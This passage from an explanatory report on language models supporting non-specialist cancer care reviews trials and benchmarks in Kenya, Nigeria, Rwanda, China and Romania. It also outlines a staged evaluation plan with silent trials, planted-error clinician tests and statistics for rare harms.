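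Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because researchers create them by inserting a wrong fact into an otherwise consistent note. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of medical notes in general, physicians consistently caught subtle contradictions that models often overlooked. One model, o1-mini, missed a treatment recommendation that conflicted with earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. GPT-4.1 caught it when given relevant examples. The models were good at simple substitutions, such as replacing a wrong diagnosis, but sometimes invented a correction.

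False alarms are also a concern, so May and colleagues' results support using a strong model to flag possible errors while a clinician decides what to change.

### The model as author or as checker

Some of the same researchers compared writing with checking in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026). They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT o4-mini-high to update a German lymphoma guideline before the experts published their own revision. The models' drafts included only 37 to 40% of the experts' 30 substantive changes, and GPT cited 12 studies that do not exist. GPT also became less accurate as its draft went on, reporting 11 of 13 trial results correctly in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. Those counts are small, but they are a reason to check the end of a long draft as closely as the beginning, since a report on a patient usually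 ends with the recommendation.

The two models together checked 28 published guidelines and found a median of 16.5 language errors in each, along with some errors of substance. One was a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score, which could have classed a high-risk patient as low-risk. A person needed only 10 to 15 minutes per guideline to verify the warnings. The comparison favours checking, because predicting a committee's decisions is much harder than spotting a misspelled drug name. Knauer and colleagues also did not have people search the guidelines independently, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

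If a clinician writes first, the model can catch her omissions, whereas a draft written by the model anchors her, and she may miss what it leaves out. If the physician in the HER2 example drafts a letter booking surgery, a good checker would flag that the letter records a 3 cm HER2-positive tumour but no appointment with an oncologist, giving her a specific objection to look into. A false warning would take her a few minutes to check, and a missed error would leave her no worse off than without the model, provided she did not treat the absence of a warning as approval.

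The model may also take the surgery in her draft as settled and correct only the grammar. Knauer and colleagues found that their models copied an invalid trial number from a published paper while writing, and caught errors reliably only when told to look for them. A hospital would need to tell the checker to question the plan as well as the wording.

Whether a model should draft letters or check them depends on how good it is at each job, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose clinicians and the model would each make a serious error in 50 of 1,000 letters. If the model drafts and clinicians miss two-thirds of its errors, about 33 remain. When clinicians draft and the model checks, about 15 remain if the model finds 88% of their errors and they accept 80% of its correct warnings. With a checker as weak as Gemma, about 36 would remain, so checking would be no better than drafting. If the model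 made only 20 serious errors to the clinicians' 50, having it draft would leave about 13, slightly fewer than the strong checker leaves. Checking also has the disadvantage that clinicians still have to write the letters.

A randomised trial in Guangzhou, China, is testing the model-first arrangement on tumour board reports. Sun Yat-sen University plans to enrol 40 junior doctors and 20 patients with breast, lung, liver, stomach or colorectal cancer, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*. The trial compares reports written with a language model's output as a reference with reports written using ordinary searches and textbooks. Three experts will score the reports. FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports* lists the main outcomes as the accuracy of the recommendations and the time spent writing. The trial began on 1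 January 2026, and WhichTrial's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* still lists it as recruiting, with completion expected on 31 December.

The results should show whether drafting help improves a document that contains a judgment. They will apply less directly to non-specialists, because the doctors in the trial are oncologists, surgeons, radiologists and pathologists with three to five years' experience. The trial also has no group in which doctors write first and the model checks their work, so it cannot show which order is safer.

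### What a non-specialist can check

Most documents in cancer care mix facts from the record with judgments about them. A non-specialist can check the facts if the model cites the source of each one, but she needs a specialist or a reliable guideline to check the judgments.

| Document | What she can check against the record | What needs specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology summary | Tumour size, receptor results, date of the latest report | Which findings change the treatment |
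| Referral letter | History, current drugs, test results | How urgent the referral is, and which tests are missing |
| Warning of an error in the notes | Whether two entries really conflict | Which entry is right, if both are plausible |
| Reply to a patient | Appointments, prescriptions, what the patient wrote | Whether a symptom can wait |
| Tumour board report | The description of the patient | The recommended treatment |

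Checking each fact in the middle column will not reveal omissions. A fixed list of required items, written by specialists for each common cancer, would help her find them, because she could see that the line for HER2 status was empty.

The clinician could let the model draft the history in the referral letter, then check each fact against its source. She would do better to write how urgent the referral is and what she is asking the specialist herself, before reading the model's version, because she can't verify those parts from the record.

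## Does the help improve care where specialists are few?

In a large Kenyan trial, patients did about equally well whether or not their clinicians had a language model, although clinicians with the model wrote better notes and treatment plans. The trial took place in general primary care, not cancer care. Language models have outscored local clinicians on written questions in Rwanda and Kenya. But even good advice can fail in a hospital that lacks the drug, test or radiotherapy machine it requires.

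### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers run most consultations. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

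AI Consult runs automatically as an officer types her notes into the record system. The language model GPT-4o analyses the notes and returns a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one. The officer can read its suggestions, copy parts of them into her notes or ignore them. The developers instructed the model to follow Kenyan treatment guidelines.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which officers had the tool, and a panel of family physicians decided which events counted as failures.

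Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so chance could explain the difference.

The adjusted and unadjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, Pipeline, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At another, Zimmerman, the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If the tool made no difference, and treatment failed in 1% of patients at Pipeline and 3% at Zimmerman, the failure rate across the two clinics would still be 2.8% with the tool and 1.8% without it. The adjusted figure compares officers within the same clinic, so it is the better estimate of the tool's effect.

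### A null result on a rare outcome

The researchers planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. There were fewer than 200 failures in all, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, which is fair in absolute terms because treatment succeeded for about 98% of patients anyway. But preventing five failures per 1,000 patients would eliminate about a quarter of all failures. The model cost 4 US cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing one failure cost about $8, excluding the software around the model.

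The trial provides weaker evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients died or were admitted to hospital in the group with the tool, compared with 17 in the group without it, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. The confidence interval ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds of death or hospital admission to almost a doubling. Detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations run for the trial's sponsor, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

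The clinics also audit their officers' work regularly, which may have left the tool little to improve. It might do more good in clinics where care is worse, but those clinics often have fewer drugs and tests, so their staff could act on less of the advice.

### Better notes without better outcomes

Expert physicians rated the notes from 2,000 consultations in the trial. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and treatment for high blood pressure. Officers could copy the model's text into their notes, so some notes may have improved more than the care they described.

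*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's comments improved care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers, who train for three years, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received the model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

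The health workers liked the model's comments and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed little or no improvement. The comments led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection, and did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

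The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

Reviewers disagreed partly because someone reading a note cannot see what the health worker missed. If she never felt the patient's armpit, neither version of her plan will mention a swollen node, and the better-written version will still look better. This matters for oncology, where most of the favourable results come from experts reading written plans. But missing facts were only part of the problem in Kano. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but it closed only a small part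 of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's.

### Warnings that officers did not follow

The physicians in the Kenyan trial also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red warning. They rated 91.8% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians thought the officers' decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Like the American generalists in the NOHARM study, these officers left out a lot of good advice.

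*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in the same clinics, found a more troubling pattern in 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. Reviewers judged 115 answers (7.8%) potentially harmful, and 67 of those influenced the officer's final note. In 118 consultations, the advice helped remove all or part of a risk in the officer's first note. So the tool helped more often than it harmed, but officers took up 58% of the potentially harmful advice and only 22% of the beneficial advice.

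That gap may be less serious than it looks. When the researchers re-examined the answers with the most serious problems, they found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" such advice without changing her plan, but she had to change it to follow good advice. Similarly, the physician who has already offered her HER2-positive patient next week's operating slot would go ahead with surgery if the model failed to object.

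### What carries over to cancer

The Kenyan findings on behaviour probably apply at least roughly to cancer care. Clinical officers are among the people a cancer tool would serve, and in Kenya they worked with real patients in consultations that typically lasted 11 minutes. There is no obvious reason they would pay more attention to a warning about a breast lump than to one about an antibiotic.

The result on treatment failure applies much less well to cancer care. Most of the patients had infections, and only 1.5% were over 55, so few can have had cancer. If one in 1,000 had an undiagnosed cancer, each group would have included four or five such patients. Even if the tool had prompted a referral for all of them, the overall failure rate would hardly have changed.

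The follow-up was also too short. If an officer told a woman that a cancerous lump was harmless, she would probably feel as well two weeks later as she did before. Unless she went back to a clinic, the trial would record her treatment as a success. The harm would appear months or years later, as a more advanced tumour or an earlier death.

Fourteen days is long enough to study some cancer emergencies, such as a fever after chemotherapy. A short trial could measure whether a tool gets these patients to hospital sooner. It would have to recruit them from cancer services, because a general clinic sees very few.

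### Models compared with local clinicians

Where no specialist is available, the alternative to a model may be a junior doctor on the telephone. Two studies compared models with that kind of help. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, mostly about everyday problems such as malaria and pregnancy. Local general practitioners, senior nurses and five models answered them. Experts then scored the answers to a sample of about 500 questions on 11 criteria, without being told who had written each answer.

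All five models outscored the clinicians. Gemini 2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners.

Most of the sample was in English, but about a fifth was in Kinyarwanda, the language in which the health workers had asked their questions. Four of the models scored 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda and still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced unusable answers. The questions differed between the two languages, which may explain some of the drop.

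The test also left out much of the difficulty of working in Kinyarwanda. The health workers recorded spoken questions. Nurses rejected about a fifth of the recordings, for reasons such as poor sound or missing information, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the rest. A health worker using a phone in a noisy clinic would have no one to check the recording or correct the transcript. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, plan to transcribe real consultations between Rwandan health workers and patients, which should be a harder test.

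*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is a Kenyan study that compared five models with 51 doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. Family physicians scored the answers out of 5.

| Criterion | Kenyan doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
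| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Contains nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which is typical of the people who advise nurses in Kenya's public clinics. But the doctors and the models had different tasks. The researchers asked the doctors to reply as they would to a nurse, and their handwritten answers had a median length of 100 words. They told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare, and the models' median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. Longer answers leave out less, and the reviewers may have guessed from the length that a model wrote them. The reviewers also agreed poorly with each other, and on some criteria no better than chance.

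Some of the doctors' low marks may reflect good judgment. Mwaniki and colleagues point out that a doctor may adapt her advice to the patient's budget or the clinic's stock, and that the scoring could count this against her. Given these results, a current model can probably give a fuller answer than a junior doctor to a clear question in English, though a nurse with patients waiting might still prefer the 100-word answer.

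### Advice that a hospital cannot follow

Models sometimes misread local conditions. In the 2024 Kenyan consultations, GPT-4o flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It also took "FGC", an officer's abbreviation for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. Agweyu and colleagues write that when its advice was inappropriate, it had often suggested tests the clinics did not offer or drugs not on the local list. Officers said such answers made them trust the tool less, which may be one reason they ignored good advice.

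These problems were rare in Nairobi, where reviewers found that only seven of the 1,469 answers failed to suit the patient's circumstances. They would probably be more common in cancer care, which depends on expensive drugs, pathology and radiotherapy. Umihanic and colleagues note that patients in poorer countries often cannot afford or obtain even essential cancer drugs.

For *Cross-sectional study on the current status of county-level cancer prevention and treatment*, Tan, Du and colleagues (2026) surveyed county-level hospitals in southwest China and received usable replies from 198 with oncology departments. Of these, 97.5% offered targeted drugs, which work only in tumours with particular features, but only 16.2% could do genetic testing themselves. The others sent samples to outside laboratories or larger hospitals, which adds to the patient's costs. About a third offered radiotherapy.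 These 198 hospitals were the better-equipped ones, because many counties in the region had no hospital with an oncology department.

Suppose a model recommends that a doctor in one of these hospitals give a lung cancer patient the drug that matches his mutation. The pharmacy may have the drug, but the doctor doesn't yet know the mutation. She needs to know where to send the tissue for testing and whether treatment can wait for the result.

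The right operation can depend on how far a patient lives from radiotherapy. A woman with a small breast tumour can often keep her breast if she has radiotherapy after surgery. If the nearest machine is a day's journey away and she can't stay near it for the course of treatment, removing the breast may be safer. A model that isn't given her location will probably recommend removing only the tumour.

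The case for the advice in the HER2 example is weaker if the hospital can't obtain the stronger drug for patients whose cancer survives the first ones. There is then much less reason to delay surgery rather than operate next week. The physician would ask the same question whether or not her hospital had the drug, so the model would need to know which drugs she can get.

Models may cope reasonably well when they are told which treatments are available and reimbursed locally. In *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer*, Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues (2026) gave four models summaries that included this information for 27 patients from a Bucharest hospital that still keeps paper records. A reviewer who did not know the source of each recommendation gave the models average scores of 4.37 to 4.48 out of 5, and gave the treatment patients actually received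 an average of 4.52.

Eight of the 21 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type, had no molecular test results when their doctors chose a treatment. Recommendations for these patients averaged a score of 4.33, compared with 4.55 for patients with results. The only recommendation that both of the study's reviewers considered potentially unsafe was a treatment a patient had actually received.

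The study was too small to show that the models were as good as the doctors. The first reviewer was married to one of the researchers, although a second reviewer also found no clear difference between the models and the doctors. More importantly for non-specialists, a senior oncologist prepared the summaries, and a family doctor might not know which facts to include.

Resource-stratified guidelines already partly adapt advice to local resources by giving different recommendations for hospitals with basic, intermediate and full facilities. *Analysis of 2023 World Health Organization cancer Essential Medicines List* compares the WHO's list with two sets of these guidelines, from NCCN and India's National Cancer Grid. A hospital with no protocol of its own could give the model the recommendations that match its facilities.

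Outside oncology, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) built a tool around Kenya's newborn care protocols and introduced it in two public hospitals (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*). Training models locally may also help. *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models* links Chinese models' higher scores on a Chinese radiotherapy exam to their local knowledge.

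China plans to introduce AI widely before much of this evidence exists. The government wants practically all primary-level institutions, including village clinics, to have AI help with diagnosis and treatment by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). It also wants larger hospitals, including the county hospitals in the survey, to adopt AI decision support widely.

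Chinese research on cancer has mostly used past records from bigger centres. For example, Xu, Liu and colleagues assessed DeepSeek-R1 as an aid to junior oncologists using the records of 320 lung cancer patients at a hospital in Xining, a provincial capital in western China. Because the study was retrospective, it cannot show whether patients would have done better with the model's help. Nobody appears to have published patient outcomes from a county hospital that uses a language model in cancer care.

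## What evaluation should come before use?

Before non-specialist clinicians rely on a language model for cancer triage or case review, their hospital should test it on recent local cases, run it silently alongside normal care, and see how its own clinicians handle good and bad advice. If the model passes, a randomised trial can show whether patients get better care. Few medical AI tools have been through all of this. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data. *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of the 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA.

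Suppose a group of 40 regional hospitals without oncologists wants a tool to stop women like the physician's patient from going straight to surgery. Each hospital sees about 60 women with new breast cancers a year, and about nine of them should have drug treatment before surgery. The project team would take these steps.

| Step | What it can reveal | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Define the user, task and excluded cases | Whether something simpler would do | Specialists could see every patient promptly anyway |
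| Test on recent local cases | Wrong and missing advice, by severity | More severe errors than the limit set beforehand |
| Run a silent trial | Missing records, unexpected patients, slow replies | Much worse results than on past cases, with no fix |
| Test clinicians with and without the tool | Good advice ignored and bad advice followed | No fewer severe errors with the tool than without it |
| Run a randomised trial | Effects on patients' care | Longer waits, or more women treated in the wrong order |
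| Monitor and retest | Errors caused by a new model or guideline | A severe error that the team cannot explain or correct |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends a very similar order.

### The user, the task and the excluded cases

The users would be the physicians and general surgeons who see these women after the biopsy. The tool would advise them on who the patient should see before her first treatment, how soon, and which test results are missing. It would not choose drugs. For a patient who is pregnant, has had breast cancer before or has cancer in other organs, its only advice would be that a specialist must decide. A missing HER2 result would not exclude a patient, because the team needs to know whether the model requests the result or guesses it.

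Exclusions can make a tool look better than it is. When Chanda and colleagues compared their retrieval system, CORA, with ordinary models, they counted only the 2,207 of 4,855 questions for which its search had found enough evidence. That was a fair way to compare the systems, but clinicians would also ask questions like the other 2,648. The evaluation team should therefore report how many patients the tool excluded or handed over, and what happened to them.

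The evaluation should also test whether the hospitals need a language model at all, by requiring it to do better than a printed card. Most of the advice in this example would fit on one: if the cancer is HER2-positive or triple-negative, and is at least 2 cm across or has reached the lymph nodes, call a medical oncologist before booking surgery. A card cannot read a record or notice that a result is missing, but it costs almost nothing and its advice never varies.

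### Recent local cases

The team would draw 300 patients at random from recent records, then add others until the sample included 300 women who should have had drugs first. For each patient, the team would give the model only the information the physician had at the time of the decision.

Recent cases reflect current guidelines and are less likely to have been in the model's training data. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, retrieval raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 by 1.4 percentage points on public exam questions, but by 10.9 points on cases published after its training ended. The two sets had different formats, which may explain part of the gap. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by more than a third in some models, although the questions required the same reasoning.

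Markers should score each answer by the harm it could do, not only by whether it agrees with guidelines. In the Kenyan clinics' 2024 consultations, the model's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, as Sivanathan and colleagues point out, yet reviewers judged 7.8% of its answers potentially harmful. In the breast cancer project, a severe error would be any answer that let a woman go to surgery without seeing an oncologist when she should have drug treatment first.

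The team could check for omissions using the completeness measure from the NOHARM benchmark. Wu and colleagues define completeness as the share of cases in which the model recommends every action whose omission would cause at least moderate harm. An answer that includes four of five such actions fails. This is strict, but a non-specialist is unlikely to add the missing action.

A model's answer to the same case can vary, so the team would ask about each patient three times in separate conversations, as Asoglu and colleagues did, and count the worst answer.

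### Reference answers when specialists disagree

The reference answers would come from three breast cancer specialists rather than from the hospitals' own past decisions, because the surgeons may have operated first on the women the tool is meant to help. Each specialist would answer every case independently, using the guideline in force at the time and without seeing the model's answer. The three would then discuss the cases on which they differed. At five minutes per case, the first round for 555 patients would take them about 140 hours in total.

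Many disagreements concern only part of an answer. Two oncologists might choose different drugs for the physician's patient, since AGO and the FDA differ on trastuzumab deruxtecan, but both would want to see her before surgery. The reference answer should record what they agree on and accept either drug. NOHARM's ratings allow for this with a middle band for uncertain actions and a label for acceptable alternatives.

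If the specialists still disagree about whether a woman needs drugs first, the right answer for a non-specialist is that an oncologist must decide, and a confident yes or no would count as an error. The team should report how often the specialists disagree, because if they disagree about a third of the patients, the model's treatment advice has been tested only on the easier two-thirds.

Another option is to have outside raters mark the specialists' answers too, as Asoglu and colleagues did with the tumour board's plans. This shows how specialists score under the same marking, which a single reference answer cannot show. It works only if the answers look alike, because raters can easily guess the source if one answer is 100 words long and the other is 800.

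### When a model may mark the answers

Specialists cannot mark thousands of answers every time the model changes, so a second model will probably have to do some of the marking. The evidence from oncology is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating reasoning models for therapy recommendations in gastrointestinal stromal tumors* found that a model's judgments of treatment plans were broadly similar to those of human raters. But in the AMIE study, automatic marking was much more lenient than specialists' marking on treatment before surgery.

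High overall agreement with specialists can also hide a marking model's failure to find severe errors. If 20 of 1,000 answers contain a severe error and the marking model misses all 20, it can still agree with the specialists on 98% of answers. The team should therefore check how many severe errors the marking model finds in several hundred local answers that specialists have already marked.

A language model that marks answers is most useful when specialists have written the criteria and it only has to check whether an answer meets them, for example whether the answer tells the physician to call an oncologist before surgery. The marking model should come from a different company than the model under test, since two versions of one model may share an outdated rule. A specialist should read every answer it marks as severely wrong and a random sample of those it passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*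 (2026), a review of such marking, also recommends that researchers report the marking model, its prompt, the data they used to validate it and its common mistakes.

### The mathematics of rare harm

Suppose the model makes no severe error in 300 cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

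(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, 300 cases without an error exclude an error rate above 1%, and 3,000 exclude one above 0.1%. About 360 women a year in the 40 hospitals should have drugs first, so a 1% error rate would mean wrong advice for three or four of them.

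Requiring a perfect score also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.2% would fail the 300-case test 45% of the time. The team could instead use 475 cases and allow one error. Passing that test would still exclude an error rate above 1%, and the same model would fail it only about 25% of the time.

A limit of 1% may be stricter than the hospitals need. If 40% of these women now have surgery without seeing an oncologist, a model that is wrong 5% of the time could still help many of them. Testing it on 60 cases without an error would be enough to rule out an error rate above 5%. The 1% limit takes more cases to test, but safe use would then depend less on clinicians noticing the model's errors.

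The 3/n rule also requires the cases to be independent. Suppose the team had invented its 300 cases by writing ten versions of each of 30 patients, changing only details such as age. A model with an outdated rule for one type of patient would get all ten versions wrong, and a model with the current rule would get all ten right. The 300 cases would then amount to only 30 separate tests. If errors within a type go together less strongly, the effective number of cases is

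n ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of cases of each type and ρ measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table shows the approximate upper limit when there are ten cases of each type and no errors.

| Clean cases | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly linked (ρ = 0.5) | Completely linked (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.55% | 1% |

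Asking about each patient three times does not triple the number of cases either, for the same reason.

Sampling real patients at random removes much of this problem, because each is then drawn separately from the patients the hospitals see. But the overall error rate can be low even if the model is always wrong for a small group. If a random sample included only 20 women who needed drugs first, getting all 20 right would rule out only error rates above 14% in that group, so the team adds more of these women.

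The limit also holds only while the model and the guideline stay the same. If experts change the guideline for HER2-positive tumours, a model that still follows the old one will be wrong about every such patient in all 40 hospitals from the same day. Doctors fall behind too, but at different times, so some will notice that a colleague's plan is out of date.

### The silent trial

*The silent trial* describes how testing a model on live cases can reveal problems, even when its output is hidden from clinicians. The model was meant to identify infants with an obstructed kidney. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys differed from those in development, and the image format had changed. After the researchers addressed these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91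 on two further sets of patients.

That model read images, but a language model could fail for similar reasons. A pathology report may arrive as a scanned page that the software cannot read. The first HER2 test may be inconclusive, with the final result due a week after the physician asks her question. Researchers who test the model on past records would miss this second problem, because those records already include the final result.

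The breast cancer team could run the tool silently in ten of the hospitals for six months, covering about 300 patients. The team would record how often a result the tool needed was missing, how long the tool took to reply, and how often a patient was outside the group it was designed for. They would also check its calibration and compare its advice with the specialists' answers. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested two small language models in a similar way, giving them each patient's registration details before the tumour board met.

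Hiding the tool's outputs from clinicians creates an ethical problem if the tool correctly warns that a patient should have drugs before surgery and the surgeon is about to operate. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS study, researchers reviewed the hidden outputs only afterwards. That would be hard to defend here, because the patient loses the chance to have drugs first once the surgeon removes the tumour. An oncologist outside the team should read each warning before the operation date and call the hospital if she agrees with it. The trial would then be a less accurate measure of usual care, but its purpose is to test the tool.

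Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The university's researchers reviewed published trials and found that some used measures with no clinical value. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANAIRI, an international project that is preparing guidance. CANAIRI's leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. That seems reasonable for a tool that advises on cancer, since a silent trial costs little and puts few patients at risk.

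### Clinicians with and without the tool

The next step is to test the clinicians. The team could randomise 90 physicians and surgeons from regional hospitals to work with their usual resources alone, with the card added, or with the tool added. Each would write plans for 12 cases based on recent local patients.

In the tool group, the advice would be right in nine cases and contain a planted error in three. Different participants would see different errors, so that every case appeared with both right and wrong advice. The errors should copy those from the earlier steps, and most should be omissions, such as a fluent reply about anaesthetic tests that never mentions an oncologist. Researchers should tell participants beforehand that some advice may be wrong and explain the errors afterwards. They should never plant errors in the care of real patients.

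Evaluators need to plant errors because good models make too few on their own. Chanda and colleagues relied on CORA's natural mistakes, and the doctor was right and the system wrong in only 48 of 736 decisions. Thirty participants given three planted errors each would make 90 decisions with bad advice. Recruiting enough doctors is feasible, since the Pakistani planted-error trial enrolled 44 and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* enrolled 72.

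A quarter of the advice in this test is wrong, far more than in practice, so the team has to reweight the results. If m is the model's severe error rate in the silent trial,

Severe errors with the tool = (1 − m) × (error rate with right advice) + m × (error rate with wrong advice)

Suppose participants make severe errors in 25% of cases with their usual resources and in 12% with the card. With the tool, the rate is 8% when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. If m is 4%, the tool's overall severe error rate is 0.96 × 8% + 0.04 × 50%, or 9.7%, which is far better than usual resources and slightly better than the card. If m were above about 9.5%, the card would lead to fewer severe errors than the tool, and the hospitals should use the card.

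This calculation assumes that clinicians are as watchful for rare errors as for common ones. They may well become less watchful when the tool is nearly always right, so the team should also repeat the calculation with a higher clinician error rate for cases where the advice is wrong. If that rate were 80%, the tool's figure would be 10.9%, still below the card's.

### A randomised trial of hospitals

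Before a large trial, two or three hospitals should use the tool on real patients for a few months while an oncologist reviews every case the same day. During this period, the team can still change the tool's wording, layout or model.

The trial would randomise hospitals rather than patients, because a surgeon who learns from the tool that one woman needs an oncologist will remember that when seeing the next patient, even one assigned to usual care. Randomising individual clinicians has the same weakness when they share patients and discuss cases.

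All 40 hospitals would have the card, because withholding it would be wrong once it had reduced errors in the previous step. Half of them would also have the tool. Doctors in the comparison hospitals may already ask public chatbots about cancer, and the team should record this rather than forbid it, because it is part of the care the tool would replace.

The main measure would be the share of women needing drugs first whose case a medical oncologist reviewed, in person or by video, before any treatment and within three weeks of the biopsy report. Suppose the share is 60% in the comparison hospitals and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. If patients were independent, that would take about 150 women in each group. But women at the same hospital see the same surgeon and face the same journey to an oncologist, so the team has to multiply this number by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, from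 the previous formula. With 15 women per hospital and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.7, so each group needs 255 women, or 17 hospitals. Twenty hospitals in each group would leave room for some to drop out. If each hospital sees nine eligible women a year, recruitment would take about 20 months.

An independent committee would examine the results after every 150 eligible women. It would stop the trial if clearly fewer women were seeing an oncologist in the hospitals with the tool, or if their median wait for a first treatment was more than two weeks longer. Checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, so the committee would need stronger evidence at an early check than at the last one.

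The team should act on a single severe error without waiting for a statistical pattern, because such errors may not be independent and one outdated rule could already have affected dozens of women. If the tool's advice wrongly led a woman to have surgery first, the team would switch off advice for her type of cancer in every hospital that day and search for similar cases.

### Measures that appear sooner than survival

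The trial could not use survival or recurrence as its main measure. By the earlier estimate, starting with surgery leads to four to eight more recurrences or deaths per hundred such women within seven years. If the tool moved 15 women in every hundred to the right treatment, it would prevent about one recurrence or death among them. Detecting a fall from 20% to 19% in the proportion of women who have a recurrence or die would take about 25,000 women in each group, and more after allowing for differences between hospitals. The trial would then need to follow them for seven years.

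Early outcomes are useful to measure if they are steps toward the outcome that matters. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring one in silent trials too.

| Measure | When the team would know it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from biopsy report to review by a medical oncologist | Within weeks | A quick review may be a poor one |
| All receptor results available before first treatment | Within weeks | Clinicians may have the results and not act on them |
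| Days from biopsy report to first treatment | One to three months | Surgery next week is fast but wrong for some women |
| Drugs and surgery in the right order | One to three months | A woman may start the drugs and not finish them |
| Right drug after surgery, given what the pathologist found | Six to nine months | The hospital may be unable to obtain the drug |

The team should report the order of treatment and the wait together, because a tool could improve the order while adding ten weeks to the wait. The team should also count the women with small tumours whom the tool sent to an oncologist unnecessarily, because these referrals take appointments from other patients.

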